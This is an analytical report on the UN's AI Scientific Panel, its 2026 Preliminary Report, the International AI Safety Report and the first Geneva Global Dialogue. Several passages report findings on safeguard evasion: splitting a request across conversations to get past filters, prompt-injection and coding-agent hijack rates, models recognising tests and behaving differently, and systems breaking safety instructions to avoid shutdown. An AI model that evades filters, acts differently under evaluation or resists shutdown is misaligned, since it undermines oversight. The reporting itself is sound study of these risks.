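Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the Panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection had not been transparent.

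Her first objection came late, since the American delegation had let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote in August 2025. At the same meeting, it called for a vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it. The charge of overreach also fits the Panel poorly, because its members cannot regulate anyone. The American worry makes more sense as a prediction that governments might write the Panel's findings into their laws, much as they do with voluntary technical standards, and that American companies would then have to comply.

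Authoritarian influence would have been a greater risk under the May draft, because China and Russia would have sat in a Plenary with a formal channel to the experts. The adopted design gives them less influence, but they can still nominate candidates. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained in the vote on its members because of the Russian expert Andrei Neznamov. Ukraine's delegate alleged that he had a management role at a leading state-owned bank and close links to other Russian institutions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The Assembly voted on all forty names together, so Ukraine could not reject him without withholding its support from the other 39.

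The complaint about transparency has some merit. The Assembly required a published call with criteria, but it did not require the Secretary-General to explain why these forty were chosen over the other 2,560 or so candidates.

### The first meetings

The members met online on 3 March 2026 and elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs. Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, also chairs the International AI Safety Report. Ressa is a journalist who co-founded the news site Rappler and shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. Their election suggests the members wanted the Panel to cover both the behaviour of advanced models and AI's effects on public information. Respondents to the Advisory Body's 2024 poll were more concerned about the effects on public information.

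Guterres told the panel's members that they had a few months to agree on working methods, set priorities, form working groups and deliver an assessment, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. They first met in person in Madrid in April, after Spain offered to host them. The Global Dialogue was due to open on 6 July, four months after the panel's online meeting.

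### How the Panel differs from the IPCC

Journalists often compare the Panel with the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, and both bodies are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. Governments have far more control over the IPCC. They help define its questions, review drafts, approve its summaries and, through its plenary, set its rules of procedure. The experts remain responsible for assessing the evidence.

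Governments can also influence IPCC reports before anyone writes them. *Delays and Disagreements*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group, reports that delegations weakened or removed established terms when they negotiated the outlines of the next reports. One was "maladaptation", which means measures against climate change that make people more vulnerable. The scholarly chapter *Governmental Approval* adds that the scientists must consider governments' sometimes contradictory interests while drafting.

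No government approves the Panel's report, and the UN cannot revise it. The Assembly can hear from the co-chairs up to twice a year and give its views, which Panel members are free to ignore. The Panel has to report every year, while the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity takes three years over each cycle and the IPCC takes longer still.

The Panel's faster schedule leaves less time for outside review than the IPCC's long cycles do. Members of the Panel commit to reviewing drafts, but the Assembly did not require anyone else to check them. The IPCC is also stricter about conflicts of interest. Its conflict-of-interest committee reported to governments at their session in Lima in October 2025. Representatives of 89 of the IPCC's 195 member countries attended that session, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

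### Independence and political legitimacy

Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, described the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Like Pouget and colleagues, he sees a trade-off between a report's scientific independence and how seriously governments take it. The developing countries wanted governments to have a limited way to guide the Panel's administration and governance. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence and mostly won.

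Oxford researchers had proposed a middle course during the talks. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommended a council of forty member states to approve the experts and their annual report. A state that disagreed with a passage could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority. This would have prevented a single government from blocking a finding, which the IPCC's consensus rule allows. The working group on risks would also have used the safety institutes' assessments, but the Assembly left this out of its resolution.

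The proposal would have made the report harder for governments to ignore, since they would have voted on it. But approval would have required two-thirds of the forty-seat council, or 27 votes, and Oweke's bloc would have held about 28 seats if the council had the same mix of countries as the Assembly. The bloc rarely agrees on everything, and the Oxford researchers wanted some seats to go to leading AI countries. Even so, a group of developing countries could sometimes have rewritten the scientists' text, and any 14 states could have blocked approval. The Assembly's design avoids this danger, but it produces a report that no government has endorsed.

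There was more agreement on keeping technology companies at a distance. Much AI research depends on industry money, and Oweke argues that this favours commercial uses over the study of effects on society. He doubts that the Panel can escape this influence, because four of its members work for big American firms. Morse and colleagues would have barred current employees of companies and governments from the main expert committee, consulted industry through an advisory council, and let up to three experts with industry ties join each working group. This seems better than disclosure alone, because the Panel needs companies' knowledge but can get it without having their employees write its conclusions.

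Governments also wanted the Panel to be independent of the UN itself, whose agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations. Oweke writes that they wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help, and were unwilling to give the job to UN ODET. But the head of UN ODET, Amandeep Gill, coordinates the Panel's secretariat, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO. The same three organisations reviewed the candidates. The UN says the secretariat's role includes "substantive support" when the Panel asks for it, which is more than Oweke says governments wanted.

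The Assembly did not specify how the Panel should make its rules, because governments could not agree on detailed principles. The members can therefore decide how to settle disagreements, handle conflicts of interest and review drafts. After the February vote, the British delegate urged them to agree on such procedures and publish them. Publication would take little effort, and it would let governments that have no say over the text judge how the Panel produced it.

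Governments retain one form of control, since they may decide at the Compact's review whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. Panel members serve until February 2029, so they will publish their first reports knowing that the governments they might offend will soon be able to change the Panel's mandate.

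## The Panel's first report and the International AI Safety Report, 2026

Yoshua Bengio led two scientific assessments of AI in 2026. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, the series that governments began at Bletchley, came out in early February. On 1 July the Panel, which he co-chairs with Maria Ressa, published its Preliminary Report, a few days before the first Global Dialogue. The two reports agree on most main points, partly because the Panel took several from the Safety Report.

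### How governments take part in the Safety Report

The UK government commissioned Bengio to chair the series, according to its *International AI Safety Report* notice. The full first edition appeared in January 2025. The writers issued two updates before the second edition because AI was changing so quickly.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition of the International AI Safety Report with a team of more than 30 people, and over 100 experts contributed. Outside specialists read the early drafts, and a full draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel nominated by governments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all sent comments. The writers decided which comments to accept.

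The advisory panel has nominees from 29 countries, including China, India, Kenya and Rwanda, and from the EU, the OECD and the UN. They give technical feedback but cannot veto any of the text. The UK government also expects them to promote the findings at home. A participating government therefore sees the evidence early and has someone at home who knows the text well, but it does not endorse the conclusions.

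Britain is more closely involved than the others. It owns the copyright, and staff of the AI Security Institute run the secretariat together with Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

The 2025 edition also discussed bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They argued that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and that a narrower report would complement broader ones, including the Panel's. At that point, the General Assembly had not yet appointed the Panel's members.

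The United States did not support the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The 2025 edition had named the US Department of Commerce, but Bengio said that for 2026 the Americans commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign. The department gave no explanation. The refusal made little difference to the text, since it doesn't need government approval and American companies and academics still contributed. But it was a political loss for a report that mostly concerns American products. Later that month the United States also voted against the Panel's membership.

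### What the Safety Report found

The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of tasks. Bengio and colleagues found rapid but uneven progress. Leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still made mistakes counting objects in a picture. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before.

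These figures were soon out of date. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time. That is a looser standard than "reliably", but the gap from the earlier figures is still very large.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks from widespread use, such as effects on jobs. Biological weapons show how hard it can be to estimate risk from a test score. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. But someone who wants to build a weapon also needs equipment, restricted materials and practical skill, and a scientist who tested the whole process might break the law.

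Researchers therefore give volunteers a similar but harmless task, and compare those who use an AI model with those who have only the internet. Most early studies found little or no benefit from using AI, though they were small and used older models. A more recent Anthropic study found that a model without safeguards gave substantial help. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind added safeguards to new models as a precaution. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they had no definitive evidence of the danger.

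Specialised biological software gets less attention. A survey of 375 such tools found that only 3 percent had any safeguards at all.

Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. They also found that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

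Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks set out in advance when a company must add certain protections, for example if a model can help a novice build a biological weapon. The companies choose the thresholds themselves, and no standard outside audit checks whether they keep their promises.

### The Panel's six weeks of writing

The Panel had less than four months between its first online meeting and publication. At the launch, according to the UN transcript, Ressa said that the writing took "about a month and a half" and that the figures went up to May. She called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She said more contested claims needed more evidence and negotiation, so the members ended up with "the minimum we all agree on".

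In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the members affirm a broad consensus but do not expect anyone to endorse every point. Readers therefore cannot tell which findings all forty members support.

The Panel sorted its findings into seven domains:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
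- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The Panel's evidence of fast progress comes mostly from standard tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be very hard for AI, the top score rose from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months. By November 2026 Anthropic had reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, so anyone still relying on the Panel's figure would have badly underestimated the best models.

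The Panel's findings on ordinary uses of AI will probably last longer. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, those who used a standard chatbot did 48 percent better in mathematics practice than those without AI, and those who used a tutoring program that gave hints did 127 percent better. But when researchers later tested what the students had learned, the chatbot group did worse than the students without AI, while the tutoring group largely avoided this harm. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening saved patients' sight because an existing care network made sure they got treatment, so a ministry that bought the software would also need clinics to treat the patients it identified.

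Language is another weakness. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers build and test AI for only a small fraction of them. The Panel estimated that over 1,000 languages already have the social and digital foundations to be included. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in a sentence to a patient about an intravenous drug.

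The Panel also reported that few organisations build advanced models. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies built 91 percent of these models, so they make most of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

This breadth is the Panel's main contribution. Bengio and colleagues deliberately left much of this material out of the International AI Safety Report, so an education or health ministry will find more to use in the Panel's report.

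### Deciding before the evidence arrives

Both reports put an "evidence dilemma" at the centre of AI policy. Governments need evidence to make good decisions, but AI changes faster than researchers can study it. A government that acts early may adopt a measure that does not work or does harm, while one that waits for proof may act only after the damage has happened.

The Safety Report gives a good example of a rule that may become outdated. Some governments decide which models need extra scrutiny by the amount of computing power used in training, as the EU does with its threshold of 10^25 calculations. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power when the model answers a question, so a model could become more dangerous without crossing the threshold. The drawback of waiting is clearer in research on jobs. Bengio said at the launch that such studies take one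 or two years, by which time newer systems have overtaken the ones they examined.

The Panel took the idea of the dilemma from the Safety Report and cited it, as it did for its claims that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill and that existing governance instruments are insufficient. At least three people worked on both reports: Bengio, and the Panel members Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who were senior advisers to his team. Pouget and colleagues had wanted such links between a UN report and an expert one, and the links do prevent needless contradictions. But readers should not count a warning that appears in both reports as two independent findings.

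The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes of ethics. It found that most operate at the level of companies, that nobody coordinates them, and that they rarely measure real effects. Some have no measurement tools, and others measure only inputs, such as money spent or people trained. UNESCO has the same difficulty showing what its Recommendation achieved. The Panel said it cannot yet answer whether these instruments work.

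### Who tests the models

According to the Panel, the companies that build frontier models also design most of the methods for testing their safety. Government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. In medicine and aviation, by contrast, outsiders must check a product before the public uses it.

This is slightly unfair to AISI and the American centre, which run their own tests. But the Panel is right about the underlying weakness, because developers can refuse both bodies access, and the EU AI Office's power to evaluate models had not yet taken effect when the report came out.

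Most countries have no national AI safety institute. The Panel found that most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Countries without this expertise depend on systems they cannot inspect or fully adapt.

The Panel said very little about safety institutes as a remedy. In a list of ways to close the gap, it wrote that national and regional institutes, together with placements of technical experts with regulators, "may help to build capacity". It did not estimate the cost or explain how a new institute would get access to an unreleased American model. Regional institutes are the most useful part of the suggestion, since several small countries could share one set of evaluators. A regional institute could start with open-weight models, as the Network did in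 its language exercise.

The Panel also listed the Network, under its old name, among venues where developers, governments and scientists talk. It described all of these venues as "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and suggested a permanent UN platform to complement them. "Partial" is fair for a group of ten members, but the Panel was judging the Network as a discussion forum, when it mostly compares testing methods.

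At the launch, an Al Jazeera journalist asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. The question was topical because in June the US government had forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to present evidence. This is a sound reason for not proposing a new body, but it does not explain why the Panel told governments so little about how the existing institutes work and what they have found.

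The Panel barely used the institutes' results either. It reported that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, but cited two academic papers rather than the Network's exercise on the same subject. Its case study of Claude Mythos Preview relies on Anthropic and on Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and does not mention that AISI had tested the same model on a simulated company network. This was a missed opportunity, because the report warns against relying on developers' own tests.

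The International AI Safety Report had an AISI secretariat but also depended heavily on companies. Its graph of model performance on biology and chemistry tests uses only figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. However, it marks references to work from AI companies with an asterisk, which the Panel's report does not do.

| | International AI Safety Report | Panel's Preliminary Report |
|---|---|---|
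| Scope | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage them | Benefits and risks of civilian AI, in seven domains |
| Authors | More than 30 writers led by Bengio | 40 members, with Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs |
| Speed | About a year from the start of planning; evidence to the end of November 2025 | Under four months from the first meeting; evidence to May 2026 |
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts; Britain provides much of the secretariat | Appoint the members; do not approve the text |
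| Outside review | Specialists, companies, civil society and government nominees | None required |
| Institutes' test results | Close links to AISI, but much of the evidence on dangerous abilities comes from companies | Almost absent; institutes appear as a way to build capacity |

### Do safeguards keep pace with capabilities?

The two reports handle this question differently. The International AI Safety Report goes through the safeguards one by one. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, but filtering is expensive and error-prone. They can train a model to refuse harmful requests by attacking it themselves and correcting its responses, but attackers keep finding new methods. Filters can block dangerous questions and answers, but a user may get around them by splitting a request across conversations. For example, someone who wants to steal a car can ask in one conversation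 where the ignition switch is and in another which wires to connect.

Bengio and colleagues cite a project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. They also cite developers' reports of how often prompt injection, which manipulates a model through malicious input, succeeded within ten attempts. Across major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, the rate fell but stayed relatively high. Bengio and colleagues conclude that safeguards are improving, but that none is reliable alone and developers should combine several.

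The web page for the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives the report's central warning as "current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities". To show this, the Panel would need to know how fast capabilities grow and how fast safeguards improve. It has plenty of evidence on capabilities, but on safeguards it offers mostly single results, such as a study in which attackers hijacked widely used coding agents in up to 84 percent of attempts. It also explains that testing is getting harder because models may have memorised the answers or may recognise a test and behave differently. These are serious problems, but they do not show whether protection is getting better or worse.

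Even so, the Panel is probably right. A model that resists more attacks than last year's can still be more dangerous if it has far more knowledge, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. But the Safety Report has the best evidence for comparing the two speeds, and that evidence shows some progress that the Panel's slogan leaves out.

The reports' positions on loss of control are compatible, though they seem to conflict. Bengio and colleagues use the term for cases in which nobody controls the system and there is no clear way to regain control. They wrote that current systems lack the abilities to cause this, but are getting better at relevant skills such as working autonomously. The Panel stressed that the risk grows as agents gain more independence, and that in laboratory tests AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Under Bengio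 and colleagues' definition, such behavior is a warning sign but not yet a loss of control if the operator can still shut the system down.

### Does the Panel's definition of AI hide the people behind it?

Eryk Salvaggio's *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026) compared the Panel's definition of AI with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023, and the EU restored "designed" in its AI Act. The Panel's definition left out "designed" and did not mention objectives. It described AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and that learn from experience.

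Salvaggio objects that this wording makes AI sound like a creature with no maker. He argues that if governments copy it, their policies will focus on what the machine does and neglect the people who built it that way. He thinks the wording reflects Bengio's concern with existential risk, and that warnings about all-powerful machines also give the industry free advertising.

Salvaggio is right about the definition, and the same habit appears elsewhere in the report. The Panel wrote that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", as though they had picked up flattery by themselves. But he also quotes the Panel's statement that the "primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions". That statement comes from the section on information and democracy and covers only systems that target and influence people, but there are similar statements in other parts of the report. The Panel wrote that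 AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable", attributed decisions about safeguards and release to private firms, and warned that teaching the public about AI cannot replace developers' responsibility. At the launch, Bengio said that AI "is developed by humans under societal rules and incentives".

The definition therefore does more to misrepresent the rest of the report than to shape it. A definition that leaves people out also doesn't necessarily let companies escape responsibility. The EU's definition doesn't say that humans set the objectives either, but other articles of the AI Act give developers detailed duties and expose them to fines. Salvaggio's worry is strongest where a government copies the definition into a new law without reading the section on democracy. The Panel could restore the word "designed" without any drawback.

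### Independence on trust

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, raised a more basic problem: outsiders have no means of checking whether the Panel is independent. They did not claim that anyone had captured it. The Panel's report names its donors, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but does not give the amounts or conditions, or publish the members' declarations of interests. Dignum had served on the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel, so she is unlikely to be hostile to the idea.

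They also complained that the Panel smoothed over disagreement, although its mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement. Ressa's account of how the report was written supports this complaint. If the members kept only what everyone could accept, they left out the claims on which well-informed scientists differ, which are often what a government most needs to understand. The Panel did list areas where it could not draw firm conclusions, including jobs, productivity and biological misuse, but it rarely explained who believes what, and why.

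Other parts of their criticism are less convincing. Tucker and colleagues wrote that the Panel covered the everyday harms of existing systems much more thinly than frontier AI, but the Panel gave whole sections to human rights, culture and children, with cases ranging from sexual deepfakes to faulty medical translation. They also thought it cast existing laws as inadequate when it could have built on them, but the Panel wrote that "most instruments needed already exist" and that the open question is how to apply them.

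Tucker and colleagues propose that the Panel publish how it chooses topics and settles disagreements, and that a standing committee review members' interests and exclude those with a conflict. They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money supports a particular piece of work. The Panel can adopt the rules on method on its own, but the funding changes depend on the member states and the UN Secretariat.

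The United Nations (2026) announced that the first comprehensive report would follow in 2027, and the Panel plans to have it ready for the second Global Dialogue in May. Until then, the Panel can publish thematic briefs, which receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

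## The first Global Dialogue in Geneva, July 2026

The Panel presented its Preliminary Report on 6 July 2026, the first morning of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups met for two days at Geneva's Palexpo centre but did not negotiate a text. Costa Rica made the most concrete proposal, which was for countries to make their AI rules and tests comparable, starting with a short list of tasks before the next Dialogue in 2027.

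### Who came and how the two days worked

Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries, which may include people who came for the other UN meetings in Geneva that week.

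The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, co-chaired the Dialogue. Guterres's executive office, ITU, UNESCO and UN ODET formed a joint secretariat (United Nations, 2026), which held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) noted that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in these consultations. Most other groups put safety first.

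The organisers grouped the Assembly's seven themes into four:

- AI's opportunities and implications
- capacity-building, access and digital foundations
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including interoperability
- human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight

Open-source software and open models, one of the original seven themes, no longer had a separate heading. Each theme had a session of two or three hours, and two sessions ran at a time. Those on safety and human rights were held at the same time on the second morning, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. A country that had sent only one AI specialist therefore had to choose between them, although the UN's idea of safe AI covers both subjects.

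The United States took part at the working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

### What Guterres asked for

Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, set four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency.

On safety, he called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. The Network was founded to work on such methods, but he did not mention it or the institutes. He also proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge, under which companies would test any system that children can access for risks specific to children, with independent oversight. They would also prevent their systems from generating sexual images of children and connect children in distress to a human.

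The red lines concerned human rights. Guterres said that in justice, healthcare and policing, machines may inform decisions but humans must make them and be accountable for them. His call for transparency was mainly about environmental impact. He wanted large AI companies to publish their carbon emissions and their water and land use, and to run every data centre on renewable energy by 2030. He also repeated his call for a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human control, although the Dialogue's mandate excludes military AI.

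Guterres could only ask for these things. The child safety pledge probably has the best prospects, because G7 leaders had called for a safer digital space for minors three weeks earlier and promised coordinated measures against AI-generated child abuse material.

### Costa Rica's minimum for 2027

The session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI lasted almost three hours. Its co-chairs were Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science and technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies and civil society. A UN official opened with a comparison to electrical sockets, which differ between countries but can still power travellers' laptops through adapters.

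Bogantes said the world did not need more AI principles. It needed a common way to prove that people were following the ones it had. According to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, a transcript of the session, she proposed "minimal viable interoperability", with five things for countries to advance before the 2027 Dialogue:

1. shared terminology
2. risk classifications that countries can compare
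3. consistent documentation
4. incident reports that work across borders
5. methods for evaluating AI in many languages

Countries could move at the speed their institutions allowed. Meanwhile they would prepare for a harder step, recognising each other's tests, audits and certificates.

Other speakers gave evidence that these gaps cause problems. An adviser from the foreign ministry of the United Arab Emirates said that no two regulators define "high-risk" AI the same way. The EU classifies systems mostly by their use. American rules, where they exist, are largely voluntary and differ by sector, and some other countries require companies to register algorithms or label content. The same model can therefore count as high-risk in one country, face few rules in another and need a government filing in a third. In 2026 the EU also postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months.

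The Emirati adviser also described a gap within countries. A government may supervise AI in banks closely because it already has a banking regulator, but ignore equally risky uses in a field without one. She thought this gap was easier to fix than differences between countries. That seems right, because a government can classify risks consistently across its own ministries without waiting for anyone else. Doing so could be a first step on Costa Rica's list.

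The same adviser pointed out that when a safety failure happens in one country, nobody has a legal duty to tell regulators in others, so it can happen again elsewhere. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to study bias in AI, wanted incident reports to include the people harmed and their demographic details. For example, a rejected job applicant cannot see that a hiring program marks women down, but a regulator with a few hundred reports that record each applicant's sex might.

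India's Centre for Responsible AI also asked for structured incident reporting, with reports from ordinary people as well as developers. A colleague read the statement because the researcher due to speak could not get a visa in time.

Latvia's delegate, whose language has about two million speakers, said that the gap between dominant and smaller languages in leading models is growing. Using AI in a small language also takes several times as many tokens, which makes it more expensive. When Latvians gathered text to train an open multilingual model, they had to filter out millions of articles from a coordinated disinformation network. They had no shared standard for recording where training data come from and no channel for warning other developers.

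Latvia asked for shared evaluation methods and open benchmarks that reflect different languages. Judging by the Network's joint exercises, a reliable Latvian test would need both translated questions and Latvian speakers to check the answers.

### Why "transparency" is hard to translate

Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, said Japan has been working with Singapore and other members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, to compare ASEAN's framework for advanced AI with the code of conduct from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023. They found some gaps but many more similarities, and most of the gaps reflected social or cultural differences. Iida thought others could compare their frameworks the same way.

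This comparison was fairly easy because both frameworks are voluntary, so a developer that follows one and misses a point in the other breaks no law. Comparisons are harder when one of the frameworks is legislation.

Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company that has to follow rules in many countries, said his company had tried to build an AI model to match requirements across different laws and standards, but found that it worked only at a high level. For example, he said, transparency in ISO's standards means that a model must be explainable, while in the EU's AI Act it means that a company must be able to produce evidence, such as system logs.

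The texts themselves are messier than his summary. ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms, calls a system transparent if appropriate information about it is available to the people concerned. It defines explainability separately, as a system's ability to express the important factors behind a result in a way humans can understand. The EU's AI Act divides the matter among several duties. For a program that ranks job applicants, the supplier must:

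- design it so that the employer can interpret the scores
- provide instructions that cover its accuracy and limits
- make sure that it records events automatically in a log

The employer must then tell applicants that it is using the program. If a rejected applicant asks, the employer must in many cases explain the program's role in the decision. Another transparency article requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines.

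A supplier could publish a clear description of its program and satisfy the ISO definition of transparency without keeping logs. Another could keep perfect logs from which a rejected applicant could learn nothing about her score. A table that matched the two texts by heading would hide both problems, because it would list "transparency" for each text.

Ahmed proposed breaking every rule down into its smallest requirements and matching those through a shared reference. This would save a lot of work, because each framework would only have to be compared with the reference. But someone would have to update the reference whenever a country changed its law, and decide when two requirements are close enough to count as the same, a question on which courts make the final decision in the EU.

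Even with a perfect comparison, a supplier would learn only what it still has to do. A European regulator would not have to accept an audit from Costa Rica unless governments agreed to recognise each other's audits, so Bogantes was sensible to treat recognition as a later step.

Leonardo Cervera Navas, of the authority that supervises AI in the EU's own institutions, thought compatibility was not enough and wanted some basic rules for AI to apply everywhere. He pointed to aviation, where the same safety rules apply in Kabul and New York. Brazil insisted that states keep the right to choose their own regulations.

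Software engineers have agreed on some standards without governments. Ravin Thambapillai, who runs the software company Credal, described one example, the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to other programs. It became the usual standard within about 18 months because it spared developers from building a separate connection for every tool. At first it lacked adequate rules for checking whether an AI system was authorised to take an action, and engineers had to add them later. Governments that want safety built into such standards have to get involved early, and an annual meeting is a slow way to do that.

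### What governments said about the institutes

The moderator asked Seema Malhotra, a British Foreign Office minister, which shared methods and standards mattered most. She described AISI's work on evaluations and safeguards, Britain's leading role in the Network, and its secretariat for the International AI Safety Report. She did not single out any method, or offer countries outside the Network a way to take part in its tests. She also mentioned a British development programme, separate from the testing of frontier models, that supports 13 AI laboratories and tools in more than 40 African languages.

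Japan, France and Australia also belong to the Network, but none of their delegates mentioned their own institutes. The French delegate called for collective work on independent evaluation of models before release, which is the institutes' speciality. The Australian delegate urged governments to build on existing efforts and named ISO, UNESCO, the G7's Hiroshima process and several others, but not the Network.

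Pakistan's delegate criticized the institutes. The delegate said a small number of states and firms were setting the benchmarks for trustworthy AI through national safety institutes and frameworks in which most of the world had no voice, and that the resulting standards would be "exported rather than shared". Pakistan wanted governments to develop safety norms through the UN, as equals.

This criticism overstates the institutes' formal power, since most of them cannot regulate anyone, but it is fair about their influence on testing methods. Moving the discussion to the UN would give Pakistan a say in the norms, but the country still could not test models itself. The delegate recognised this, saying "A nation cannot trust what it cannot assess", and asked for shared tools and pooled expertise.

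A Panel member from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, was more positive. She cited the Network's multilingual testing as a model for cooperation, because each country examined different languages with a common method and the results gave everyone more evidence than one country could produce alone. She also suggested that trusted organisations combine evidence from AI systems in use in different countries, while protecting commercial secrets and privacy.

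Finlay made the most direct proposal for joining the two efforts. She wanted the Dialogue to be the "connective tissue" between the Panel, the Network and other scientific work, such as the International AI Safety Report and a forthcoming safety report from the Global South. Nobody in the session took up the proposal. In their closing points, she and Bogantes called for independent third-party testing in general and did not mention the Network.

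The link could give the Panel test results that it has no right to demand, but only from institutes willing to share them.

Celeste Saulo, who heads the World Meteorological Organization, explained that shared evidence works in her field because countries have exchanged weather data for more than 150 years and learn to trust a forecast by comparing it with the weather that follows. AI evaluators can check some claims against results in the same way, such as the accuracy of a translation, but they have no comparable result for checking a claim that a model could not help someone build a weapon.

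### Money for AI capacity

Guterres has taken up the Advisory Body's idea of a Global Fund for AI, which would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. He announced a $3 billion target in New Delhi in February 2026, according to the United Nations. In Geneva he said he would soon send his recommendations to the General Assembly.

There is no public record of any government or company pledging money to the fund. Guterres put private investment in AI infrastructure in 2025 at nearly half a trillion dollars, so the fund's target equals about two days of that investment. His term ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor will have to decide how hard to press for the money.

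The fund's stated purposes do not include testing AI systems, although both Latvia and Pakistan asked for help with evaluation. Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, called the lack of oversight capacity one of the least-discussed AI divides, as quoted in ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*. A country could receive computing power from the fund and still have nobody who knows how to check a hiring program for bias.

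Guterres has had more success with a less expensive proposal, a UN-supported network of centres that will share training and knowledge about AI. More than 20 governments have nominated centres for it. This network is separate from the AI safety institutes' Network.

Better coordination among UN bodies could also help. On the second day, ITU, UNESCO and UNDP launched an expanded UN AI Resource Hub, a website where governments can look up help from UN bodies. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, UNESCO's Mariya Gabriel said 66 UN entities were running 623 AI initiatives, only 87 of which involved more than one entity. Most of the work was on tools and research, with much less on training. A small ministry can now find these offers in one place, but it may still have to deal with several agencies that do similar things.

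The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, argued in *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that governments need to back their commitments with financing and measurable progress.

### What the co-chairs recorded

López and Tammsaar published a summary after the meeting. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they observed four areas of "emerging convergence":

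- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
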